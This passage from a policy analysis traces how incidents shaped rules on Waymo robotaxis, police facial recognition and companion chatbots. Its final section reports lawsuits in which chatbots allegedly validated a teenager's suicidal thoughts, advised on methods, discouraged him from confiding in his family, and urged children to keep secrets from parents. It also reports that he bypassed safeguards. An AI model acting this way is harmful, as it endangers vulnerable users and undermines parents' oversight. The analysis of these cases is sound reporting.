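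After Waymo resumed freeway rides, the problem recurred. NHTSA's recall notice lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo sent out an update on 6 November. Three more cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, but sources disagree on whether this happened after the update, which would mean the new fix had failed. Wilkins, following the notice, dates it to a few days after the update, while the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives 5 November. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, supports the later date in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

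Around the same time, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280, and the clip spread widely, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). On 11 November, one day short of a year after the service began, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

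On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no remedy for it yet, and said that the freeway incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which the car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Both recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

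In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and both NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked car and the robotaxi had braked to under 6 mph. The injuries were minor. The DMV imposed its restriction ten months later, over construction zones in which nobody had been hurt, even though most people would rank hitting a child outside a school among the accidents most likely to end a robotaxi service.

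### Texas and the federal government

In 2017 Texas barred its cities from regulating driverless cars and left the companies largely alone. Since late May 2026 companies have needed a state licence, which the state can withdraw, to operate commercially without a driver. They must also give the authorities an emergency response plan. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the rules to cases in which robotaxis blocked first responders. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) introduces them with two local incidents, a Waymo trying to enter a carpool lane the wrong way in March 2026 and another driving into flood water in April.

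The Houston incidents happened after the legislature passed the underlying law in 2025, so they could not have prompted it. The obstruction of emergency crews is a better explanation. Austin had been logging complaints about driverless cars since 2023, when Cruise still operated there, and the requirement for an emergency plan directly addresses that obstruction.

Federal officials are both tightening and loosening the rules. In a July 2026 interview, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, described plans to test "behavioral competencies", the things a self-driving car must be able to do on the road, such as coping with situations that human drivers commonly meet (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Morrison wants an objective standard so that manufacturers can know whether a car passes. NHTSA will first ask for comments and hopes to finish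 before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, which would be faster than the four-year average for federal rules in GAO's sample.

Meanwhile, NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in cars that no human will drive, and is looking at the rules on mirrors and steering wheels too. Tesla wants to sell such a car, the Cybercab. Dropping pedal rules while considering behavioural tests makes some sense, because a pedal rule assumes a human driver, and if software is driving, the regulator should care how it drives. But the pedal proposal was already out in June, when regulators were still asking for ideas for the behavioural tests. If both continue at this pace, cars without manual controls could reach the road well before there is a federal test of how they drive.

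### Which of these rules came from an incident

The four tests sort these cases fairly cleanly.

| Rule | Draft | Speed | Text | Elsewhere | Likely role of the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona suspends Uber, 2018 | None | 8 days | Stops one company, leaves testing rules alone | Uber stopped everywhere by itself | Sole cause |
| California suspends Cruise, 2023 | Power existed, no plan to use it | 22 days | Covers the car's behaviour and the concealment | Cruise stopped before other states acted | Sole cause, together with the concealment |
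| China restricts advertising and updates, 2025 | Notice a month earlier | 18 days | Covers marketing and software, not roadworks | US deaths in Teslas led to crash reporting | Accelerator |
| Texas licenses operators, 2026 | Statute passed in 2025 | On the statute's timetable | Matches blocked emergency crews | California wrote similar duties | Coincidence, for the Houston incidents |
| California bars Waymo from freeways, 2026 | Power existed from April 2026 | About a week | Exact match | Waymo paused elsewhere by itself | Repeated incidents, not one |

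An incident was enough by itself only where an official withdrew one company's permission. Ducey and the DMV needed no new law, and the company's name was already on the document. In each case, the general rules that bind every company had a longer history, and an accident at most sped up their adoption.

Little in California's 2026 regulations responds directly to the Cruise crash. The state now lets local emergency officials order robotaxis out of an area, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV. These rules address the stalled cars that San Francisco had complained about since before the crash. The new standards for remote staff are more closely related to the crash, since Cruise's staff in Arizona could see a woman on the bonnet but had no way to stop the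 car in time. The most useful legacy may be the DMV's new power to impose limited restrictions, which let it close the freeways to Waymo and leave the city streets open.

Developers still have a strong reason to fear a vivid accident, because losing a permit can put a company out of business even if the law doesn't change.

### Crash rates per mile

None of these incidents shows whether robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. In 2018, the year Herzberg died, crashes killed 36,560 people on American roads, according to the NTSB's later testimony to the Senate. Nearly all of those crashes involved human drivers. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year, so there were about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

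Uber's test cars had driven roughly 3 million miles by March 2018. Human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.03 deaths over that distance, and Uber's cars caused one. A single death is very thin evidence, but a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had only about a 3% chance of any death by then. In this case, the crash was some evidence that the cars were less safe than human drivers, and the alarm it caused was reasonable.

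Waymo has driven far more miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano and other Waymo researchers, compares the company's driverless cars with human drivers. Waymo's rate is the number of crashes of a given severity per mile, including those where the Waymo was not at fault. The human rate comes from police records in the same areas, with more weight given to the districts where Waymo drives most and the count of injury crashes raised to allow for unreported ones.

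Human drivers have about 0.23 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone, which would be about 13 over 56.7 million miles. Waymo had two over that distance, or 85% fewer. Because two is a small number, the true reduction could be between about 40% and 99%. Compared with human drivers, Waymo also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. Waymo keeps updating the comparison on its website, and by September 2025 it covered 127 million miles, with about 90% fewer serious crashes.

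The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, reached a similar result using insurance claims. It found two injury claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Claims depend on who was to blame and don't rely on police records. The two studies therefore don't share all the same weaknesses, although Waymo staff took part in both.

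The comparison with human drivers has several limits. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a careful person in a new car would be harder to beat. Deaths are too rare to compare. At the human rate, about 1.4 deaths would be expected over 127 million miles, and a company would need to drive about 265 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are safer. The figures also describe city streets. Waymo opened its freeway service to the public only in November 2025, so the 127 million miles provide almost no evidence of how its cars behave on freeways, from which California has now barred them.

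Crash rates also leave out every failure that ends without a crash, such as Waymo's 19 passes of Austin school buses or a robotaxi holding up an ambulance. Reports from American bus drivers suggest that motorists illegally pass stopped school buses about 39 million times a year, or roughly once for every 80,000 miles driven nationwide. At that rate, human drivers would make 19 passes in about 1.5 million miles. The school district counted the passes but not Waymo's miles in Austin, so its count doesn't give a rate to compare with the human one. Even if the cars were no worse than people, NHTSA would have a reason to treat them differently. A motorist who is fined for passing a bus may learn from it, but every Waymo runs the same software, and the cars were still passing buses a year after the company said it had corrected the fault.

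## Facial recognition: city bans, wrongful arrests and slow law

American robotaxi companies have to report their crashes, and the largest also publishes the miles it drives. But police departments that use facial recognition to search for suspects seldom have to report the searches or the arrests that follow, so the public usually learns of a failure only when somebody sues or talks to a journalist. San Francisco banned the technology a year before the public knew of any American police had jailed over a false match.

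### How a police face search works

An officer starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a shop's security camera. The software finds the face and converts its features into a numerical code called a template. It compares this template with those of stored photographs, usually mugshots and driving licence pictures, scores each comparison for similarity, and returns a ranked list of candidates. A person then decides whether any candidate is the person in the probe image. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that wants police to stop using the technology, describes these steps in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026). The ACLU is backing the lawsuit, which Robert Dillon, a Florida man, brought over his arrest.

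A score of 93% means that two templates are close on the vendor's own scale, not that there is a 93% chance that both pictures show the same person. Some vendors use a scale of 0 to 1,000 instead of percentages.

Large databases make false matches more likely. Florida's system, which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for at least 196 agencies, held over 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose that the software lists only faces above a certain score, and that a stranger's photograph reaches that score once in a million comparisons. One search would then produce, on average,

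38,500,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 38.5

photographs of innocent people. If the database also had a picture of the culprit, it would be one of about 40 on the list. If it didn't, every candidate would be wrong. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and a real search may do better or worse, partly depending on the probe image. People sit still and face the camera for a licence photograph, but a thief on a shop's camera is often in shadow, at an angle or half hidden by a cap.

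### How a false match becomes an arrest

Police departments usually tell officers to treat a candidate from a face search as a lead that needs checking. The most common check is a photo lineup, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit from several pictures, but lineups work badly after a face search.

Suppose a thief has a round face, heavy eyebrows and a short beard. The software is designed to find similar faces, and it returns an innocent man with the same features. A detective chooses five pictures of people who look like the innocent man and shows them to a witness alongside his. The witness remembers the thief and picks the closest face, which is very likely to be the innocent man's. The detective now seems to have a match and an eyewitness, but the witness has only repeated the software's mistake. According to the ACLU's complaint, a witness picked out the false match in this way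 in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States.

Officers who compare the photos themselves can make the same mistake. In February 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks after an officer compared the pictures and agreed with the software. Parks had been miles from the crime and could prove it, but he spent ten days in jail. The complaint cites tests in which even professional face examiners were wrong about 30% of the time on simulated searches. People also tend to trust precise-looking numbers from machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias.

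### Bans before any known victim

The campaign against police face searches began with studies. In early 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested how well three companies' software could tell men's faces from women's. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Guessing a person's sex is a different task from finding a face in a database, so these figures don't show how often a police search fails.

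That July the ACLU used Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, when the company recommended a much higher one for police work. But the test showed what an officer might get without changing the settings. Like the planners of the Alar campaign, the ACLU knew how to get a risk into the news, and it did so using well-known people and without harming anyone.

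San Francisco's supervisors voted 8–1 on 14 May 2019 to stop all city departments from using facial recognition. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed within about two months. Stronger evidence of bias came only in December, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published tests of 189 algorithms. Many of them, when comparing two pictures, falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, though the gap was much smaller for some of the most accurate algorithms.

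No wrongful arrest could have prompted these first bans. When San Francisco voted, Parks was still facing criminal charges, and national reporters didn't cover his case until December 2020. The nearest thing to a known case was that of Willie Allen Lynch, whom detectives in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested in 2015 over a $50 sale of crack cocaine. Lynch said the software had picked out the wrong man but couldn't get the records he needed to argue this in court. San Francisco could also act easily because its police said they weren't using the technology, whereas a ban on robotaxis would have removed a service from the streets.

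### June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck, and protests spread across the United States. Facial recognition played no part in Floyd's death. On 8 June, IBM told Congress it would no longer sell general-purpose facial recognition software. On 10 June, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and it later extended the ban indefinitely. On 11 June, Microsoft announced that it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law.

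Robert Williams's arrest was first reported on 24 June, when Michigan Public's *Detroit Police arrested a man based on facial recognition* (2020) appeared and the story became national news. The companies had made their decisions about two weeks earlier, so they were not reacting to the report. Boston's council also voted for a ban on 24 June, but it had held a hearing on the proposal earlier that month.

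Floyd's killing best fits the accelerator role. Campaigners, shareholders and some of Amazon's own staff had already been asking the company to stop selling to the police since 2018. The companies acted within 17 days of the killing. Their promises responded to anger at the police in general and did nothing about how officers restrain people, so they fail the test of whether a rule addresses what went wrong.

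Microsoft was also campaigning for a law that would let police use the technology under certain conditions, and it backed one that Washington state passed in 2020. The ACLU of Maine criticised that law for authorising police across Washington to use face searches. The moratoria had little effect on the searches that were going wrong. Detroit, for instance, had bought its software from DataWorks Plus, a smaller company in South Carolina.

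### What changed in Detroit

In 2018 somebody stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A face search using grainy security video matched the thief to an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, who is Black. Detroit police showed six photographs to a Shinola employee who had not been there during the theft, and the employee picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him at his home in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

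Accounts differ on whether the arrest led to the city's first policy on face searches. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the police department says it created one after the incident. But BridgeDetroit, a local news site, reports that the city's police commissioners approved the first policy in 2019. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* says there was no policy when police ran the search. Police most likely ran the search before the commissioners acted and made the arrest afterwards.

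If so, the arrest happened under rules that already limited face searches to violent crimes and home invasions and barred arrests based on a match alone. Those rules had a gap, because officers who added a lineup could believe they had two pieces of evidence.

Williams sued in April 2021, and the case lasted three years. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after another false match and another lineup. She was eight months pregnant, and the carjacker had not been visibly pregnant. Her lawsuit made the news that August, and the police chief, James White, announced new rules the same month. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that he barred lineups from including pictures found by face search and required two captains to review any warrant request that involved the technology.

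Detroit settled with Williams on 28 June 2024. The city paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and did not admit liability. The terms of the agreement, which is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), correspond closely to the mistakes in his case.

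| What happened to Williams | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| The video was grainy | Examiners reject unsuitable images, and their report lists every flaw in the image and every edit to it |
| The software chose an old photograph | The report gives the photograph's date and says how many other pictures of that person the database holds |
| A lineup followed directly from the match | Officers need independent evidence before they hold a lineup, and cannot use a picture found by the search |
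| The witness had not seen the theft | Only eyewitnesses take part, and nobody tells them about the search |
| A match and a lineup led to an arrest | An arrest needs further reliable evidence beyond both |

An innocent man may resemble the thief in only one of his photographs. If the database holds five photographs of him and the software picks out only one, an examiner has a reason to doubt the match.

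The agreement also requires a second examiner and a supervisor to approve every lead, and officers must attach the report on the search to any warrant request. Detroit can't weaken these protections for four years, and the federal court can enforce them during that time. The agreement doesn't make the police stop using the technology, which is what Williams wanted most.

Williams's arrest seems to have been necessary for most of these terms. The settlement addresses what went wrong in his case, and nobody had written a version of the key lineup rule before his arrest. But the lawsuit had run for more than two years when Woodruff's case became public, and White then announced some of the same restrictions within days. Her arrest probably sped up a change that Williams's had started. Williams also had lawyers from the ACLU and a University of Michigan law clinic working on his case for years,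 which most wrongly arrested people do not have.

Use fell sharply after the rules. BridgeDetroit reports 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 figure is down 91% from 2023, which implies about 100 searches that year. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. The department attributes the fall to the new procedures, though it also stopped paying for its own software in 2022 and now relies on the state police's system.

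### Later arrests

The ACLU's complaint gives the dates of 12 wrongful arrests and of the first public reports about them, which show how long a failure can go unreported.

| Person | Investigating police | Arrest | Public report | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | Feb 2019 | Dec 2020 | 22 |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | Jul 2019 | Jul 2020 | 12 |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | Jan 2020 | Jun 2020 | 5 |
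| Kimberlee Williams | Maryland | Jun 2021 | Apr 2026 | 58 |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | Aug 2021 | Jan 2025 | 41 |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police | Mar 2022 | Feb 2023 | 11 |
| Randal Quran Reid | Louisiana | Nov 2022 | Jan 2023 | 2 |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | Feb 2023 | Aug 2023 | 6 |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix | Oct 2024 | Jan 2026 | 15 |
| Trevis Williams | New York | Apr 2025 | Aug 2025 | 4 |
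| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | Jul 2025 | Mar 2026 | 8 |
| Beau Burgess | Orlando | Aug 2025 | Feb 2026 | 6 |

Robert Williams was therefore the first victim to become known, though there were earlier ones. Cases took a median of nine and a half months to emerge, and two took more than three years, so the list for 2025 and 2026 is almost certainly incomplete.

The Fargo case is among the worst for time lost. Police in Tennessee, where Lipps lives, arrested her at Fargo's request. She spent six months in jail and is suing, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026).

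One night in November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. A facial recognition search gave Robert Dillon a match score of 93%. Dillon, a commercial crabber, lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers and says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, but witnesses had described the suspect as a regular customer. According to his complaint, the officer also knew that a database of licence plate sightings had not placed Dillon's vehicles in the county at the time, but left this out of the warrant application. The witness who picked him from a lineup had not seen the crime. Dillon spent a night in jail in 2024 and had to pledge his truck to pay the bond.

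These are a plaintiff's allegations, and the city and the Jacksonville sheriff declined to comment. The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs the database, says in ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful arrest* (2026) that its results are "never 'matches'" and that any blame lies with the officer. Jacksonville Beach's written policy had called the results strictly investigative leads since 2022.

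Sheriff T.K. Waters of Jacksonville once said of any officer who offered a face match as grounds for arrest, "I would probably kick you out of my office" (Waagmeester, 2026, *Law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*). In June 2026 it emerged that his own officers had relied on a false match in a car theft case. The suspect, Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail.

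Telling police to treat a match as a lead has clearly not been enough. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a Washington Post investigation that found officers routinely skipped their own protocols. Guariglia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which wants a ban, but the Florida cases fit the finding.

### The Kentucky ruling

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, ruled on whether such an arrest is constitutional. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for allegedly trying to cash a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, alleging that Kilmer had relied only on a face match.

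Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". For now, the judge also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer had argued that he had not violated one.

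The ruling takes the plaintiff's account as true, as is standard at this stage, and Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, can still contest the facts. District court rulings don't bind other judges, though lawyers for Lipps and Dillon will probably cite this one. The ruling covers uncorroborated matches but leaves open whether a lineup built around a match counts as corroboration. Most of the known wrongful arrests involved a lineup, so a detective could follow the ruling's wording and still repeat Detroit's mistake.

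The ruling applied the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures, which dates from 1791, so the principle predates the incident. But a court can't apply a principle until an injured person sues, while a city council can act on a study, as San Francisco's did. This probably explains why wrongful arrests have had more influence on court orders and settlements than on the first bans.

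### Which legislatures acted

*Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025), by a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, lists 15 states that had limited police use by the end of 2024. Seven of them barred arrests based solely on a match, roughly the rule that failed in Detroit. Montana in 2023 and Utah in 2024 went further and required a warrant for most searches. Maryland's 2024 law limits searches to serious crimes and requires prosecutors to tell defendants about the searches. In 2023, a New Jersey court also required that defendants be told.

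Indiana's legislature came closest to the Detroit terms. Under a 2025 law, quoted in Counsel Stack's *Indiana § 35-33-4.5-8* (2026), police may not hold a lineup after a face search unless they have other evidence against the suspect. The clause is part of a broader act on lineups and took effect five years after Williams's arrest became public. No case in the ACLU's list comes from Indiana, so the legislature may have been responding to an incident in another state.

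Several governments loosened their limits. Virginia in effect banned local police from using the technology in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, in 2022. New Orleans adopted a ban in December 2020 and partly lifted it in July 2022, when murders were rising. The Security Industry Association's *Nation's Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) says both reversed course once the bans' effect on investigations became clear. The association represents companies that sell such systems, and the reversals show only that officials believed the bans were hurting investigations. California's ban on face recognition in police body cameras expired in January 2023.

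The reversals came between December 2020 and January 2023, when no new wrongful arrest became public. By the time New Orleans voted, police elsewhere had wrongly arrested Kimberlee Williams, Christopher Gatlin and Alonzo Sawyer, but the councillors could not have known. The news from New Orleans was about murders. When failures stay hidden for years, legislators have no new cases to remind them why they passed a ban.

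Congress has not passed a law on facial recognition. In September 2026, members revived a bill that would require Congress to explicitly approve federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, almost six years after Nijeer Parks's arrest by New Jersey police became public. The bill's sponsors want to know how police use the technology before deciding on restrictions (Janoski, 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*).

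By the end of 2024, the public knew of six wrongful arrests, by police in Michigan, New Jersey, Maryland and Louisiana. Two of these four states had statewide limits by then, counting New Jersey's court ruling, as did 13 of the other 46. That is 50% against 28%, but the comparison is rough, since one state more or less would change the first figure to 75% or 25%. Michigan had three of the six arrests but no state law. Its best-known case changed the rules of one police department, while other departments in Michigan could still ask the state police for searches.

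### How many searches lie behind the known cases

The complaint's total of 15 is a minimum, and it depends on which cases are included. Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's own system matched his face (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). The complaint's account of earlier cases doesn't name Killinger or Osorio.

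People can't complain about a face search they don't know about, and police seldom mention these searches. In a brief in Woodruff's case, the ACLU (2024) cites a Washington Post report on this lack of disclosure. Defendants who plead guilty to avoid a trial may never learn of the search. Many of the known victims had unusually strong proof of innocence, such as a late pregnancy or a home hundreds of miles away. Someone who lived two streets from the crime and was alone that evening would have had much more trouble getting charges dropped.

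Exposure, here the number of searches, is also mostly unknown. New York's police reported 9,850 requests in 2019, which produced 2,510 possible matches. The department said then that it knew of no false arrest in the city based on a match, six years before it arrested Trevis Williams. Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs taken from the internet, told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for American police, a figure that also served to advertise its product.

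Only Detroit's data allow an estimate of the rate of wrongful arrests, and the estimate is weak. Detroit police requested 115 facial recognition searches in 2020, and 60% produced a possible match. If both figures were the same every year from 2019 to 2023, police made 575 searches and got 345 possible matches. There were three known wrongful arrests, or one for every 192 searches and every 115 possible matches. Police may have searched more or less often in the other years, so the true rate could be lower or higher.

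At Detroit's rate, a million searches would have led to about 5,200 wrongful arrests, while the public knows of fewer than 20. Detroit may have been unusually careless, many of Clearview's searches may have been repeated attempts or searches for victims and witnesses, or most wrongful arrests elsewhere may never have become public. The known cases aren't enough to determine which explanation matters most or how many guilty people police found with the technology. Detroit says it has no figures on the arrests or convictions that followed its searches.

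Under the Williams settlement, Detroit had to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a face search lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and record whether officers had independent evidence. The police department told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that it had finished the audit, but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

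## Chatbots: the deaths of teenagers and the laws that followed

A false face match can stay hidden for years, but Microsoft's chatbot Tay failed publicly on Twitter within hours of its release on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated the style of a young American woman and learned from the people who wrote to it. Some users discovered that it would repeat whatever they told it to, and organised to feed it racist and misogynist abuse. Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours and more than 90,000 tweets. Peter Lee, who ran the company's research, apologised and said that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

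Newspapers around the world covered Tay, but no legislature or regulator changed a rule because of it. Nobody was injured, Microsoft withdrew the product before anyone could demand it, and no politician had a chatbot bill ready to introduce. In Kingdon's terms, Tay was a problem, but the policy and politics were missing.

A death doesn't always lead to a law. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported, without naming him, that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations, largely about climate change, with a character on an app called Chai. The app's maker added a crisis message, and a Belgian minister called for clearer lines of responsibility, but no chatbot law followed. The two cases that did change laws involved American teenagers, whose parents gave their names and campaigned in public.

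### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, many of them designed by other users. Sewell Setzer III, from Orlando, Florida, began using it in 2023 and grew attached to a character based on the television series *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024, aged 14.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on 22 October 2024. She alleged that its characters held sexual conversations with her son and presented themselves as a real person, a psychotherapist and an adult lover. She also alleged that the company built the app to keep children talking and alerted nobody when he wrote about suicide. She also sued Google, because it had hired the company's founders that summer.

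Character.AI said it was heartbroken, denied the allegations, and on the day of the lawsuit announced new protections, including a message that points users who mention suicide to a crisis line. Google said it played no part in designing or running the app. In court, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects what its characters write. In May 2025 the judge rejected that defence for the time being and let Garcia proceed with her claim that the app was a defective product, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a California legislative staff analysis written for a hearing. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app contributed to his death.

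As with wrongful arrests, the first case to become known was not the first to occur. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2023, three months before Setzer. Her family also blamed Character.AI, but did not sue until September 2025.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in autumn 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family, advised him on methods and encouraged him to drink alcohol. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but nobody intervened, and that the company rushed safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, to release it before a competitor's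 model.

In its court filing that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards.

Much of what each side says could be true at once, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and give a dangerous answer another time. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in longer ones. The transcripts alone can't show whether different answers would have saved their son's life.

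### Inquiries and limits for minors

Officials acted quickly after the Raines sued. On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children. Five days later, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee. That month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told OpenAI he had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT and children, according to Fortune (2025).

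Pressure had also come from Reuters, which in August published parts of an internal Meta document that permitted the company's chatbots to have "romantic" and "sensual" conversations with children. In Semafor's *Uncommon bonds*, a Meta spokesperson blamed erroneous notes in a document that the company later removed. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that, among other things, had urged children to keep secrets from their parents or stop taking prescribed medication.

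The companies changed their products faster than the law changed. OpenAI announced parental controls on 2 September, a week after the Raines sued, though it said the work was already under way. Parents would be able to link their account to their child's, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. Meta followed in October with its own controls and time limits. Character.AI went furthest. At the end of October, a year after Garcia's lawsuit, it announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, which many teenagers did every day.

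More lawsuits followed. Those against OpenAI included cases over the deaths of a 17-year-old in Georgia and a 23-year-old in Texas in the summer of 2025. According to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026), a father sued Google in early March 2026, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life.

### California's first law

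The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) records that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued. State senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker had introduced it in January, three months before the Raines' son died, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. His death therefore did not prompt the bill, but his case drew public attention to it when it was already well advanced.

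Setzer's death better explains the bill. Padilla and Becker introduced it three months after Garcia sued, Garcia campaigned for it, and its terms closely follow her complaint. A company must tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise. It must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps against sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

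Utah and New York acted before California, contrary to Tech.co's headline. Utah regulated mental health chatbots in March 2025, and that May New York used its annual budget to require makers of AI companions to have a protocol for suicidal users.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or sexual conversations. Newsom feared that the bill might effectively ban all chatbots for minors, because no developer can guarantee that a chatbot will never say something harmful. He promised to work on another bill the following year.

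### Adam's Law

That bill became SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, along with 12 other bills on children's online safety, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

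The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It therefore probably covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as apps sold as companions, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a guide by two lawyers. Some duties in the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), closely match the Raines' allegations, others address Garcia's, and a few have little to do with either death.

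| Duty towards users under 18 | Alleged failure it answers | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable measures against encouraging suicide, self-harm or drinking | ChatGPT validated suicidal thoughts and encouraged alcohol | Raine |
| Take reasonable measures against discouraging a child from confiding in an adult | ChatGPT steered him away from his family | Raine |
| Respond to a credible, imminent threat of suicide by telling a linked parent or connecting the child to a crisis line | Nobody alerted the parents | Both |
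| Limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day unless a parent changes the limits | Long daily conversations | Both |
| Switch off memory of earlier conversations by default, with exceptions from age 16 | The chatbot drew on months of confidences | Raine |
| Assess risks before release and submit to independent audits | OpenAI hurried its safety tests | Raine |
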